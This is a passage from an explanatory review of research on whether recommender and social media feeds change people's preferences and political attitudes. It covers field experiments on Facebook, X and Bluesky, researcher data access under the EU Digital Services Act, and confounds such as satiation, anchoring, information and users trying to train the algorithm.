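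Their solution is to follow people over time. Let $x_t$ be how much someone watches in week $t$, and $u_t$ how much the platform recommends. They assume that

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

The auditor wants to know $g$, the effect of recommendations. The function $f$ describes how much of last week's viewing carries over, and $\xi_t$ is chance variation, such as a week at home with a cold. The platform responds to current viewing through $h$ and to its own earlier recommendations through $r$.

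An auditor could compare two groups of viewers who each watched four hours of cooking videos this week. Last week, people in the first group each watched ten hours and people in the second each watched one. Because the platform takes its earlier recommendations into account, it now recommends 30 cooking videos to each person in the first group and 10 to each person in the second. If they watch six hours and four hours respectively next week, the auditor attributes the two extra hours to the 20 extra recommendations, or six minutes per recommendation. Chance events in people's lives made the groups' viewing differ last week and match this week, which created the comparison without the platform choosing anything at random.

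Cheng and colleagues prove when this works. Chance must affect viewing strongly enough in several consecutive weeks, and its effects must be independent from one week to the next. The platform must respond to these variations so that people with the same current viewing get different recommendations. If both equations are linear, one such shock is enough, provided the auditor has a longer record. They tested the approach on a simulated recommender and on economic data, but not on a live platform.

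For preference shifts, the most doubtful assumption is that the past matters only through the previous week's viewing and recommendations. In the example, the first group watched ten hours last week, perhaps because its members like cooking more. If this lasting taste alone would have added an hour next week, the estimate is twice the true effect of three minutes per recommendation. Cheng and colleagues suggest including lasting interests and habits in $x_t$, but an auditor would first have to measure them, and nobody observes these preferences directly. The method could still be useful where experiments are impossible. But standard methods gave the wrong answer on Pandora's unrandomized records, so it would be wise to test this one first on a platform where a randomized experiment can check the result.

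### What the law lets researchers see

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to the companies' own data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that these now include ChatGPT. Article 40(12) covers public data, and Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to minors. A study of how a feed changes political preferences might qualify, but a study of how it changes preferences for ramen would not.

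The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the rules for these requests. Its examples of what researchers can request include the results of pre-launch A/B tests of new features, each user's history of exposure and engagement, and the data that a platform uses to personalize recommendations. The list is illustrative, so researchers could also ask for a long-running holdout, but they would have to make the case for it.

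The regulation doesn't mention exploration logs or propensities. An exposure history contains what a user saw and did, which is most of an exploration log, but researchers can't reweight it without the propensities. They would need to request these explicitly, along with documentation of how the system randomized. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, which would be true if its ranker is deterministic or it never recorded the propensities. Commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusal.

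Another obstacle is that neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. The average result of an A/B test fits that description. A researcher could learn from it whether the new version increased clicks, but not which users changed, which users left, or what each group would have chosen from the same list.

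As of mid-September 2026, researchers had obtained no data by this route. The application portal opened on October 28, 2025, and one team requested TikTok data that day. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February on five of seven counts, including insufficient proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). By May, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and received no data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still not approved any requests by September 16, according to Bruns's report of a talk that day by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS.

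Even a successful request would only give researchers data that a company already holds, and wouldn't let them decide who gets which feed or for how long. To do that, outsiders have to change the feed from the user's side, as Powermeter does, or use a setting the platform already offers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used such a setting when they randomly assigned X users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed and surveyed their political attitudes.

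## What field experiments on feeds have found about attitudes

Several teams, including Gauthier and colleagues, have changed real people's feeds and then surveyed their political attitudes. A feed might gradually shift a view about immigration or a taste for ramen, though the view isn't a preference in quite the same way. Researchers can ask about the view directly in a survey instead of inferring it from clicks.

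The most common outcome in these experiments is *affective polarization*, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one. Researchers often measure it with a *feeling thermometer*, which runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They also combine several questions into an index and report effects in standard deviations (SD), which reflect how much people differ from one another. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) surveyed American social media users whose thermometer gap averaged 40 points, with an SD of 35. An effect of 0.03 SD would therefore change the gap by about one point.

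### The 2020 election experiments

Academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US presidential election, from September 24 to December 23. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with reverse-chronological ones. According to IDDP's summary of the paper (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly.

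Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the ranked feed but moved down all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. The share from sources with the opposite political leaning rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, which replaced less than half of the lost like-minded content, and politically mixed sources replaced the rest.

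The researchers measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the data ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the outcomes. The eighth estimate, for how closely people's votes and opinions of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD (range 0.001 to 0.111) and was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real, people became slightly more consistent partisans after seeing *less* like-minded content.

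The treatment changed a large share of the feed but only a small amount of political content. Treated users saw about 92 items a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. About 7% of what the median Facebook user sees is political. If the same percentage applies to the 51-item difference, the treatment removed three or four political posts from like-minded sources a day.

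For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. Their stopping rule would have ended the treatment before the election if certain measures of individual welfare had changed much more than expected.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which greatly reduced the political news people saw. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that after three months, in a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users, this too had changed neither polarization nor individual political attitudes.

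### A control group whose feed changed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta altered the control group's feed during the chronological-feed experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The drop began around November 3, 40 days into the 91-day experiment.

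Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues think the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of this difference. Comparing the two teams' percentages can't show how much, because the teams defined untrustworthy content differently and Meta has not published the timing of most of the changes.

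Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the objection alongside a letter from the original authors. Their 2023 paper had already acknowledged that the results might have differed under another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

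One of the two policies changed partway through the experiment, which makes an induced shift harder to measure. For more than half of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook. If the ordinary version polarizes people more, their estimate of the effect of replacing it is too low. Their null result still holds for the feeds that people saw, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook in a normal year. This is probably less of a problem for Nyhan and colleagues, because the emergency changes presumably reached both of their groups.

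Researchers can avoid this by supplying every feed themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment with 2,000 American partisans on the social network Bluesky during the 2024 campaign. For eight weeks, each participant had one of three custom feeds. One imitated the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users.

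### Reranking particular kinds of posts

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted posts that express antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), they used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. They moved these posts down in one experiment and added more of them near the top in another. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day study, so the treatment lasted a week.

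According to Stray and colleagues, reducing the hostile posts lowered polarization by about 2.1 points on the thermometer scale. This is a large effect for one week, given that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year. But Piccardi and colleagues measured polarization during the treatment and at its end, so the change may have been temporary. People may feel warmer toward the other side after a week of seeing fewer insults from it, then cool again once the usual number returns.

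Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with more kinds of change. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. A browser extension then applied one of the five, or no change, to each participant's desktop feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit:

- The first moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and curiosity.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
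- The third replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- The fifth added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings.

The main sample had 9,386 people. Averaged over all five algorithms, the polarization index fell by 0.027 SD, with a standard error of 0.012, which gives a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.051. The thermometer gap alone fell by 1.5 points, which was not significant at the 5% level (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.1). The second and fifth algorithms had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

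The team registered ten main outcomes in advance. If none of them had changed and they were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one would look as strong as the polarization result. On the other hand, most of the algorithms were designed to reduce polarization, so the researchers didn't pick out this outcome afterwards. All five estimates also pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the researchers compared all five groups with the same control group. If the control group became a little more polarized by chance, every algorithm would appear to reduce polarization.

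The treatment was also shorter and weaker than "six months" suggests. The algorithms started between early September and late October 2024, about 12 to 19 weeks before the last survey in mid-January. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, and the main estimate also uses one from just before the election. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, and their phone feeds did not change.

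Stray and colleagues compare their result with that of Levy (2021), who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side and found a reduction of 0.96 points. The results of the three experiments are broadly consistent, with falls of about one to two points. Liu and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that short-term exposure to "filter-bubble" recommendations had limited effects on polarization in experiments based on YouTube. Stray and colleagues class that work with lab studies on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use.

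### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds regardless of which they had been using, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About 85% of the 4,965 people who answered the final survey said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

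This produced two experiments, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. The effect was 0.12 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It was 0.11 SD for policy priorities (0.02 to 0.20), 0.08 SD for the belief that criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable (0.01 to 0.16), and 0.12 SD for pro-Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine (0.03 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these.

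The averages for the four groups show the pattern:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

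After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, former chronological users gave answers much like those of people who had been on it all along. The answers of people who left the algorithmic feed did not change.

A lack of statistical power doesn't explain the second result, because the switch-off experiment had three times as many people as the switch-on experiment. Its estimate for the overall index was 0.017 SD in the conservative direction, and the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been about −0.12, which is far outside that interval. The two estimates should also sum to about zero if the effects are equal and opposite, but they sum to 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05.

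Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32), and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. Among participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5). Switching the algorithm off didn't significantly change whom people followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts they already followed.

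This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm combines results from two groups. One group found accounts through the algorithm during the experiment. The other had used the algorithm beforehand and did not drop accounts after leaving it, but the researchers didn't observe how those users had found the accounts.

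The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment. Chronological users were older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits could contribute. For example, people who change a default setting might also react differently to what they read.

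### What a removal experiment misses

Suppose a man has used a recipe app for three years, and its feed has raised his liking for ramen from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Researchers then remove the feed for seven weeks. He still follows four ramen cooks and owns ramen bowls, and his liking falls only to 6.9. If the researchers take that 0.1-point drop as the feed's effect, they will miss nearly all of the three points it caused.

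More generally, call the algorithmic feed A and the alternative B, and divide a user's history into the years before an experiment and the weeks during it. Let $u(A,B)$ be the user's attitude after A in the first period and B in the second. The whole induced shift then has two parts:

$$u(A,A) - u(B,B) = \underbrace{[u(A,A) - u(A,B)]}_{\text{effect of removal}} + \underbrace{[u(A,B) - u(B,B)]}_{\text{left over from earlier exposure}}$$

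A removal experiment with established users estimates only the first part. All its participants have the same kind of past, so none has the history needed for $u(B,B)$. In the ramen example, the first part is 0.1 and the second is 2.9. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years.

A switch-on experiment estimates $u(B,A) - u(B,B)$, which includes the effect of first exposure. But the people who can take part are unusual because they have avoided the default. Some may also have used the algorithm before, so it could already have had part of its effect on them.

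The best participants would be new users whom the platform assigns to a feed when they sign up, as Facebook does with its group that sees no ads. They carry no effects from earlier exposure, and they haven't yet chosen between feeds. The experiment would have to last as long as the shift takes to develop.

There is some evidence against a large leftover effect on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their treatment affected new and long-time users differently. If years of exposure had gradually made people's attitudes harder to change, recent joiners should have responded more. But this evidence is weak if the feed has most of its effect in the first few months, because almost everyone in the study would have been on Facebook for longer than that.

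The X result also leaves open what persists. If people keep their opinions only because they keep seeing the same activists, the lasting change may be more in the accounts they follow than in the people themselves. Gauthier and colleagues could have tested this with a follow-up period in which everyone saw the same posts, regardless of whom they followed. If the groups' opinions had then converged, the followed accounts would have been maintaining the difference, and if not, the change in people's opinions would no longer have depended on their feeds.

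### Why the results differ

The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. The experiments give these results for affective polarization:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | People | Longest treatment before a survey | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content | 23,377 | 13 weeks | Within 0.03 SD of zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 1,256 in two experiments | 1 week | Fall of about 2.1 points |
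| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | About 7 weeks | 0.00 SD (about −0.04 to 0.03) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | About 7 weeks | 0.00 SD (about −0.02 to 0.03) |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms | 9,386 | 19 weeks | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) |

(Gauthier and colleagues combined affective polarization with party identification, and their intervals here come from the reported p-values.)

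Stray and colleagues reported a reduction, and Nyhan and colleagues reported no measurable effect. An effect of 0.027 SD would fit both sets of results. The main difference is that Stray and colleagues' interval just excludes zero.

The choice of outcome matters more. Over the same seven weeks, the same X users changed their views on Ukraine and the Trump investigations but not their feelings about the parties. This makes sense if people have felt the same way about the parties for decades but are still forming opinions about recent events. Researchers who measured only polarization would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. But the choice of outcome can't explain everything, because Nyhan and colleagues also asked about policy issues and found no effect.

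The treatments also differed in how much political content they affected. Piccardi and colleagues changed the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party, whereas most of the posts Nyhan and colleagues moved down had no obvious connection to politics. In 2023, X's algorithm promoted conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans. If an algorithm instead pushes each side further toward its own views, the effects could cancel out on a left-right scale.

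Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The shortest treatment produced the largest change on the thermometer, possibly because of mood, well-chosen posts or luck. In a small study, only large estimates can be statistically significant, so the significant ones tend to be too high. Not all short treatments changed attitudes much. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared the algorithmic and chronological timelines on X for a week. The intervention quickly changed the news people saw, but their attitudes toward the platform and the news on it mostly stayed the same, even though one might expect these to be easier to change than party loyalties.

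### What a null result excludes

The interval around a null estimate shows which effects are too large to fit the data. Nyhan and colleagues' limit of 0.12 SD, which is for their least precise outcome, would be about four points on a thermometer with a standard deviation of 35. For affective polarization, they calculate that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 SD in their sample, or less than one point. Their result is therefore strong evidence that a few weeks with a third less like-minded content would not noticeably reduce polarization.

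The three Meta experiments are weak evidence about whether Facebook has polarized the country. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham notes that they found effects of less than 0.03 SD after about a month and a half, compared with a nationwide rise in polarization of 1.1 SD. He concludes that the experiments were not big enough to test whether social media contributed substantially to that rise, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it did.

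Suppose that feeds caused a fifth of the rise, or 0.22 SD, at an even pace over ten years. Six weeks of exposure would then contribute about 0.0025 SD. Removing that contribution entirely would produce an effect less than a seventh of the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could detect. They would have needed more than a million participants to detect it, because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. Their experiment could detect a cause of this size only if changing the feed quickly reversed the effects of earlier exposure, and the X result suggests that those effects may not reverse quickly.

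A small positive result is ambiguous for the same reason. An effect of 0.027 SD after a few months might be the start of a steady decline or the most the new algorithms will ever achieve. Stray and colleagues think they probably measured the final level, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust to a change in ads, so it isn't safe to assume that three months is enough for every outcome.

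Nyhan and colleagues also checked whether an average of zero could be hiding opposite shifts in different subgroups, defined by characteristics such as ideology, digital literacy and earlier exposure to political content. None of their 272 estimates was significant after correction. Large opposite effects between these subgroups are therefore unlikely, but there could still be some between people who differ in ways the survey didn't cover.

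A null result for individuals also doesn't show what would happen to a whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently reduce segregation in the debate as a whole, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in individuals' polarization.

Finally, people's behavior can change while their surveyed attitudes stay the same. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, treated users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but became more likely to like, comment on or share the ones they did see. Someone looking only at this rate might have concluded that the treatment had strengthened users' preference for their own side, but there was no sign of this in their survey answers.

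## Whether changed clicks and ratings show changed preferences

A feed can change what people click without changing what they want, so a sceptic would not be surprised that Nyhan and colleagues' participants changed their behavior but not their attitudes. People may click differently because they are tired of something, have learned something new about it, are influenced by a score on the screen, or want to train the algorithm.

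Random assignment can establish that a feed changed users' behavior, but not that their behavior changed because their tastes did. Even a user learning effect, measured with the system's personalization held fixed, could come from any of these sources.

### Two explanations for the same choices

Take the user from the interleaving example, who picked ramen over curry 40% of the time before using the app and 70% of the time after six months of policy A. Let $v$ be how much more she values ramen than curry, and let $w$ stand for everything else that affects which one she taps. Her chance of picking ramen is

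$$P(\text{ramen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v+w)}}$$

At the start, $v$ was −0.4 and $w$ was 0. Two explanations fit her later choices equally well:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{changed preference:}\quad & v = 0.85,\; w = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P = 70\% \\
\text{changed choice rule:}\quad & v = -0.4,\; w = 1.25 \;\Rightarrow\; P = 70\%
\end{aligned}$$

Only the sum $v + w$ affects what she picks, so no number of recorded choices would separate $v$ from $w$. Adding other dishes doesn't help either if $w$ can differ from dish to dish. Carroll and colleagues assume a known choice formula, which amounts to fixing $w$ in advance.

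The same argument applies to null results. If $v$ rises by 1.25 and $w$ falls by 1.25, her choices stay the same even though her preference has changed. So the sceptic can't use unchanged clicks as evidence that a feed didn't change people's preferences.

To tell whether preferences changed, an experimenter has to measure choices in a situation where $w$ is the same for both groups. This requires knowing what $w$ might contain, and researchers have run experiments on each of the main candidates.

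### The same comics in a different order

*Satiation* is a decline in enjoyment after repeated consumption. Someone who has eaten ramen ten nights in a row may choose curry on the eleventh without liking ramen any less in the long run.

Leqi and colleagues gave two groups the same 50 comics, ten from each of five genres. In one group, 40 people read the genres in rotation. In the other, 38 people read all ten comics from one genre before starting the next. Everyone rated each comic from 1 to 9. Mean ratings in the rotation group were 0.57 points higher for liberal political comics (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84), 0.45 points higher for conservative political comics, and 0.29 points higher for family comics. The differences for the other two genres were not significant.

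The ratings alone don't show that the rotating feed made people fonder of liberal political cartoons. A simpler explanation is that readers who saw one genre at a time got tired of ten such cartoons in a row. Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also have grown tired of the whole task, since few people normally read 50 comics in one sitting. Without rotation, the last genre came entirely at the end, when readers were probably most bored. The study had no later session to check whether people's enjoyment recovered.

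The averages also combine opposite effects in two groups. The rotating order raised the rating of liberal political comics by 1.48 points among people who didn't read comics daily and lowered it by 0.66 among daily readers. The other four genres showed the same pattern. Light readers might want variety while heavy readers prefer to settle into one series, but each subgroup had only 16 to 23 people. Nobody had rated any comics beforehand, so a few generous raters in one subgroup could have raised its ratings for all five genres.

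The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Leqi and colleagues calculated them by resampling the ratings at each step separately, which treats one person's ten ratings of a genre as if they came from ten different people. They also tested the 0.57-point difference by shuffling people between the two orders, and it was significant. The order of the comics therefore probably mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

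Satiation can also hide a real shift. Suppose six months of policy A raised $v$ by 1.25, but the user has just eaten only ramen for a week, which lowers $w$ by 1.5. She would pick ramen 34% of the time, less often than before she used the app. After a month's break, she would pick it 70% of the time. An experimenter who measured her preference on the last day of the treatment would get the direction of the shift wrong.

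### Ratings that follow the score on the screen

Many recommenders display a predicted rating beside each item. *Anchoring* is the tendency for people's judgments to move towards a number they have just seen. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues found that people rated films they had already seen higher when the system displayed a higher prediction, and lower when it displayed a lower one.

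*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Adomavicius and colleagues, makes it less likely that the people rating films had half forgotten them and took the prediction as a hint. In two of its three laboratory experiments, people rated television programs immediately after watching them. The displayed predictions still influenced their ratings, and the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the predictions.

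*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews this line of work. Raising the displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale raises people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars, for films, television programs, songs and jokes alike. If a recipe app displayed 4.5 stars instead of 3.5 beside a ramen dish, its users might rate the dish a third of a star higher. The app would then record these ratings as evidence that its prediction was right.

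Anchoring also affected what people would pay, which matters because a rating costs nothing and people might give it carelessly. In one experiment, participants named their own price for songs, from 0 to 99 cents. When researchers added one star to a song's predicted rating, participants offered almost 20% more, even when they had to listen to a sample first. A high score may make a song sound better, or people may trust the score more than their own judgment.

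The anchoring objection doesn't apply to every feed. Adomavicius and colleagues report no detectable bias in people's later judgments when the system gave them a list of top picks without ratings. Most social media feeds don't show a prediction of how much the user will like each post, but they do show counts of likes. These might have a similar effect, since average ratings from other users biased people about as much as personal predictions did.

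### Learning about a film without a change of taste

MovieLens is a noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 1,006 MovieLens users over about six months to study how recommendations change what people know about films and which ones they watch.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of 250 with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films only from the first set. It asked about films from the second set in surveys, so users saw their posters, but it never recommended them. The third set was a control that the site left out of its recommendations and surveys.

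People watched about 1.2% of the matched control films, 1.4% of the films they saw only in surveys and 3.2% of the recommended films, so recommending a film more than doubled viewing compared with showing it only in a survey. A general change in taste can't explain these differences, because each person had films in all three sets. Someone who had grown fonder of thrillers during the experiment would have watched more thrillers from every set. This strongly supports the sceptic, and the evidence comes from ordinary life, because people watched the films outside MovieLens.

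The researchers used the surveys to try to find out why. The surveys showed users a film's title and poster, and asked what rating they would expect to give the film and how certain they were. *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), the researchers' plan for the experiment, predicted that recommendations would move users' expectations towards the site's predicted rating and make users more certain. On average, neither happened. Recommendations had these effects only when users had been very uncertain about a film, and the effects were small. Where uncertainty had been highest, it fell by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and expectations moved about 0.06 points closer to the site's prediction.

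People were more likely to watch films they felt surer about and expected to like. But judging by that relationship, belief changes of this size would raise viewing by only about 0.1 percentage points, while the actual gain over survey films was 1.8 points. The surveys may have missed the largest changes, because people who had already watched a film no longer had an expectation to report. Recommendations also made people more likely to look up a film. They opened the details page of about 5.7% of recommended films, compared with 1.2% of similar films that had only appeared in surveys.

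*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, the paper's 2026 version, concludes that giving people information about a film matters more than bringing it to their attention, particularly for less experienced users. The survey comparison may exaggerate this difference, because a survey showed a poster briefly, while the home page could recommend the same film again on later visits. Some of the gain may therefore come from repeated reminders. The sceptic's point holds either way, since people can respond to a reminder or to information about a film without their tastes changing.

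*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) gives another example of information changing people's choices. In a large online experiment, product ratings led people to better products when everyone agreed on which were better, but did not leave people better off when tastes differed.

Information is a harder problem than satiation for long experiments because its effects can last. If a man learns in March that ramen takes twenty minutes to cook, he will probably still know it in September. People also learn by trying things, and Aridor and colleagues found evidence that watching one film teaches people about similar ones. If a feed leads someone to try ramen, it could change what he eats for years because he discovers a taste he already had.

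### Liking a song to train the algorithm

Users often know that a system learns from their clicks. A woman who would enjoy a ramen video might scroll past it because she doesn't want a month of them. Whether she clicks therefore depends on both how much she likes the video and what she expects the system to do next.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of user. A *naive* user responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable now, while a *strategic* user also considers how the response will affect later recommendations. Two people with identical tastes can therefore behave differently if they have different beliefs about the algorithm.

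To test whether people act strategically, the researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

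People who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought listening time mattered. The songs came from the same random process and the instructions were assigned at random, so a difference in musical taste is very unlikely to explain the gap. People who expected personal recommendations also used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

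Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. However, participants told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than those told nothing, although neither set of instructions mentioned those buttons. If participants were trying to shape their recommendations, the instructions should have had the most effect on those who expected to get recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of that. They suggest that participants brought assumptions from services such as Spotify. Habit may therefore explain part of the result. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms, for example by ignoring things they liked or using a private browser window.

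Users who change their behavior to influence what they are shown could easily distort a comparison between two feeds. For example, users of X can look up its published weights and find that replies count more under one policy than under another. If they then reply less to posts they don't want to see again, their reply rate will fall even though their preferences haven't changed.

### What better measurement can rule out

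The reply to the sceptic is that these rival explanations make different predictions. Satiation should fade during a break, for instance, and people have no reason to train an algorithm that can't see what they choose. Experimenters can use four kinds of measurement to narrow the possibilities:

| Measurement | Largely excludes | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same unfamiliar items for both groups, without scores | Anchoring, and differences in what the system offers | Satiation, information, training the algorithm |
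| A delay, with the same feed for everyone | Satiation | Information, training the algorithm, possibly anchoring |
| A survey by outsiders that also asks about beliefs | Training the algorithm, and information that the questions cover | Satiation, anchoring on remembered scores |
| A real choice away from the platform | Training the algorithm | Satiation, information, anchoring on remembered scores |

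The test items should be unfamiliar because people may remember a score they saw months ago. Neither group will have seen a score for a new noodle dish. What people have learned about noodles in general can still make the dish more appealing to them, so using unfamiliar items reduces the role of information without eliminating it.

The right length for the delay is uncertain. Adomavicius and colleagues noted in 2022 that little research had examined whether anchoring lasts for a day, a week or a month. A preference shift might also fade before a test at three months could detect it, so measuring several times would be safer. If the gap between the groups disappears within days, satiation or mood is a likely explanation. If it settles at a steady level, something more lasting has changed, though that could be a belief rather than a preference.

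Surveys can measure beliefs directly, as the MovieLens surveys did. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) publishes such data so that other researchers can study how recommendations affect what people expect and how those expectations affect what they watch. The survey has to be separate from the recommender, because people who think their answers will shape their feed have a reason to answer strategically.

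Researchers should also ask people what they want now instead of what they used to like, since people can misremember their past ratings. After the comics experiment, Leqi and colleagues asked people whether they had rated particular comics five or higher. Those who had read one genre at a time were right 58% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had read the genres in rotation and 50% for random guessing. When asked which comics they had read, both groups were right about 90% of the time.

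Choices made away from the platform also can't fully show whether preferences changed. MovieLens users watched films elsewhere, and recommendations still affected which ones they watched. The song experiment showed that using real money doesn't remove anchoring if people can see the scores.

The four measurements give much stronger evidence together, but none of the experiments on satiation, anchoring, information or strategic behavior used them all. Suppose the recipe app randomly assigns users to policy A or B for six months, then gives everyone the same feed for a month. Outside researchers then offer each person a free meal from a menu of unfamiliar dishes, listing the ingredients but no ratings, and promise not to tell the app what anyone chooses. If A's users still choose noodle dishes more often than B's users, satiation, anchoring and attempts to train the algorithm become unlikely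 explanations.

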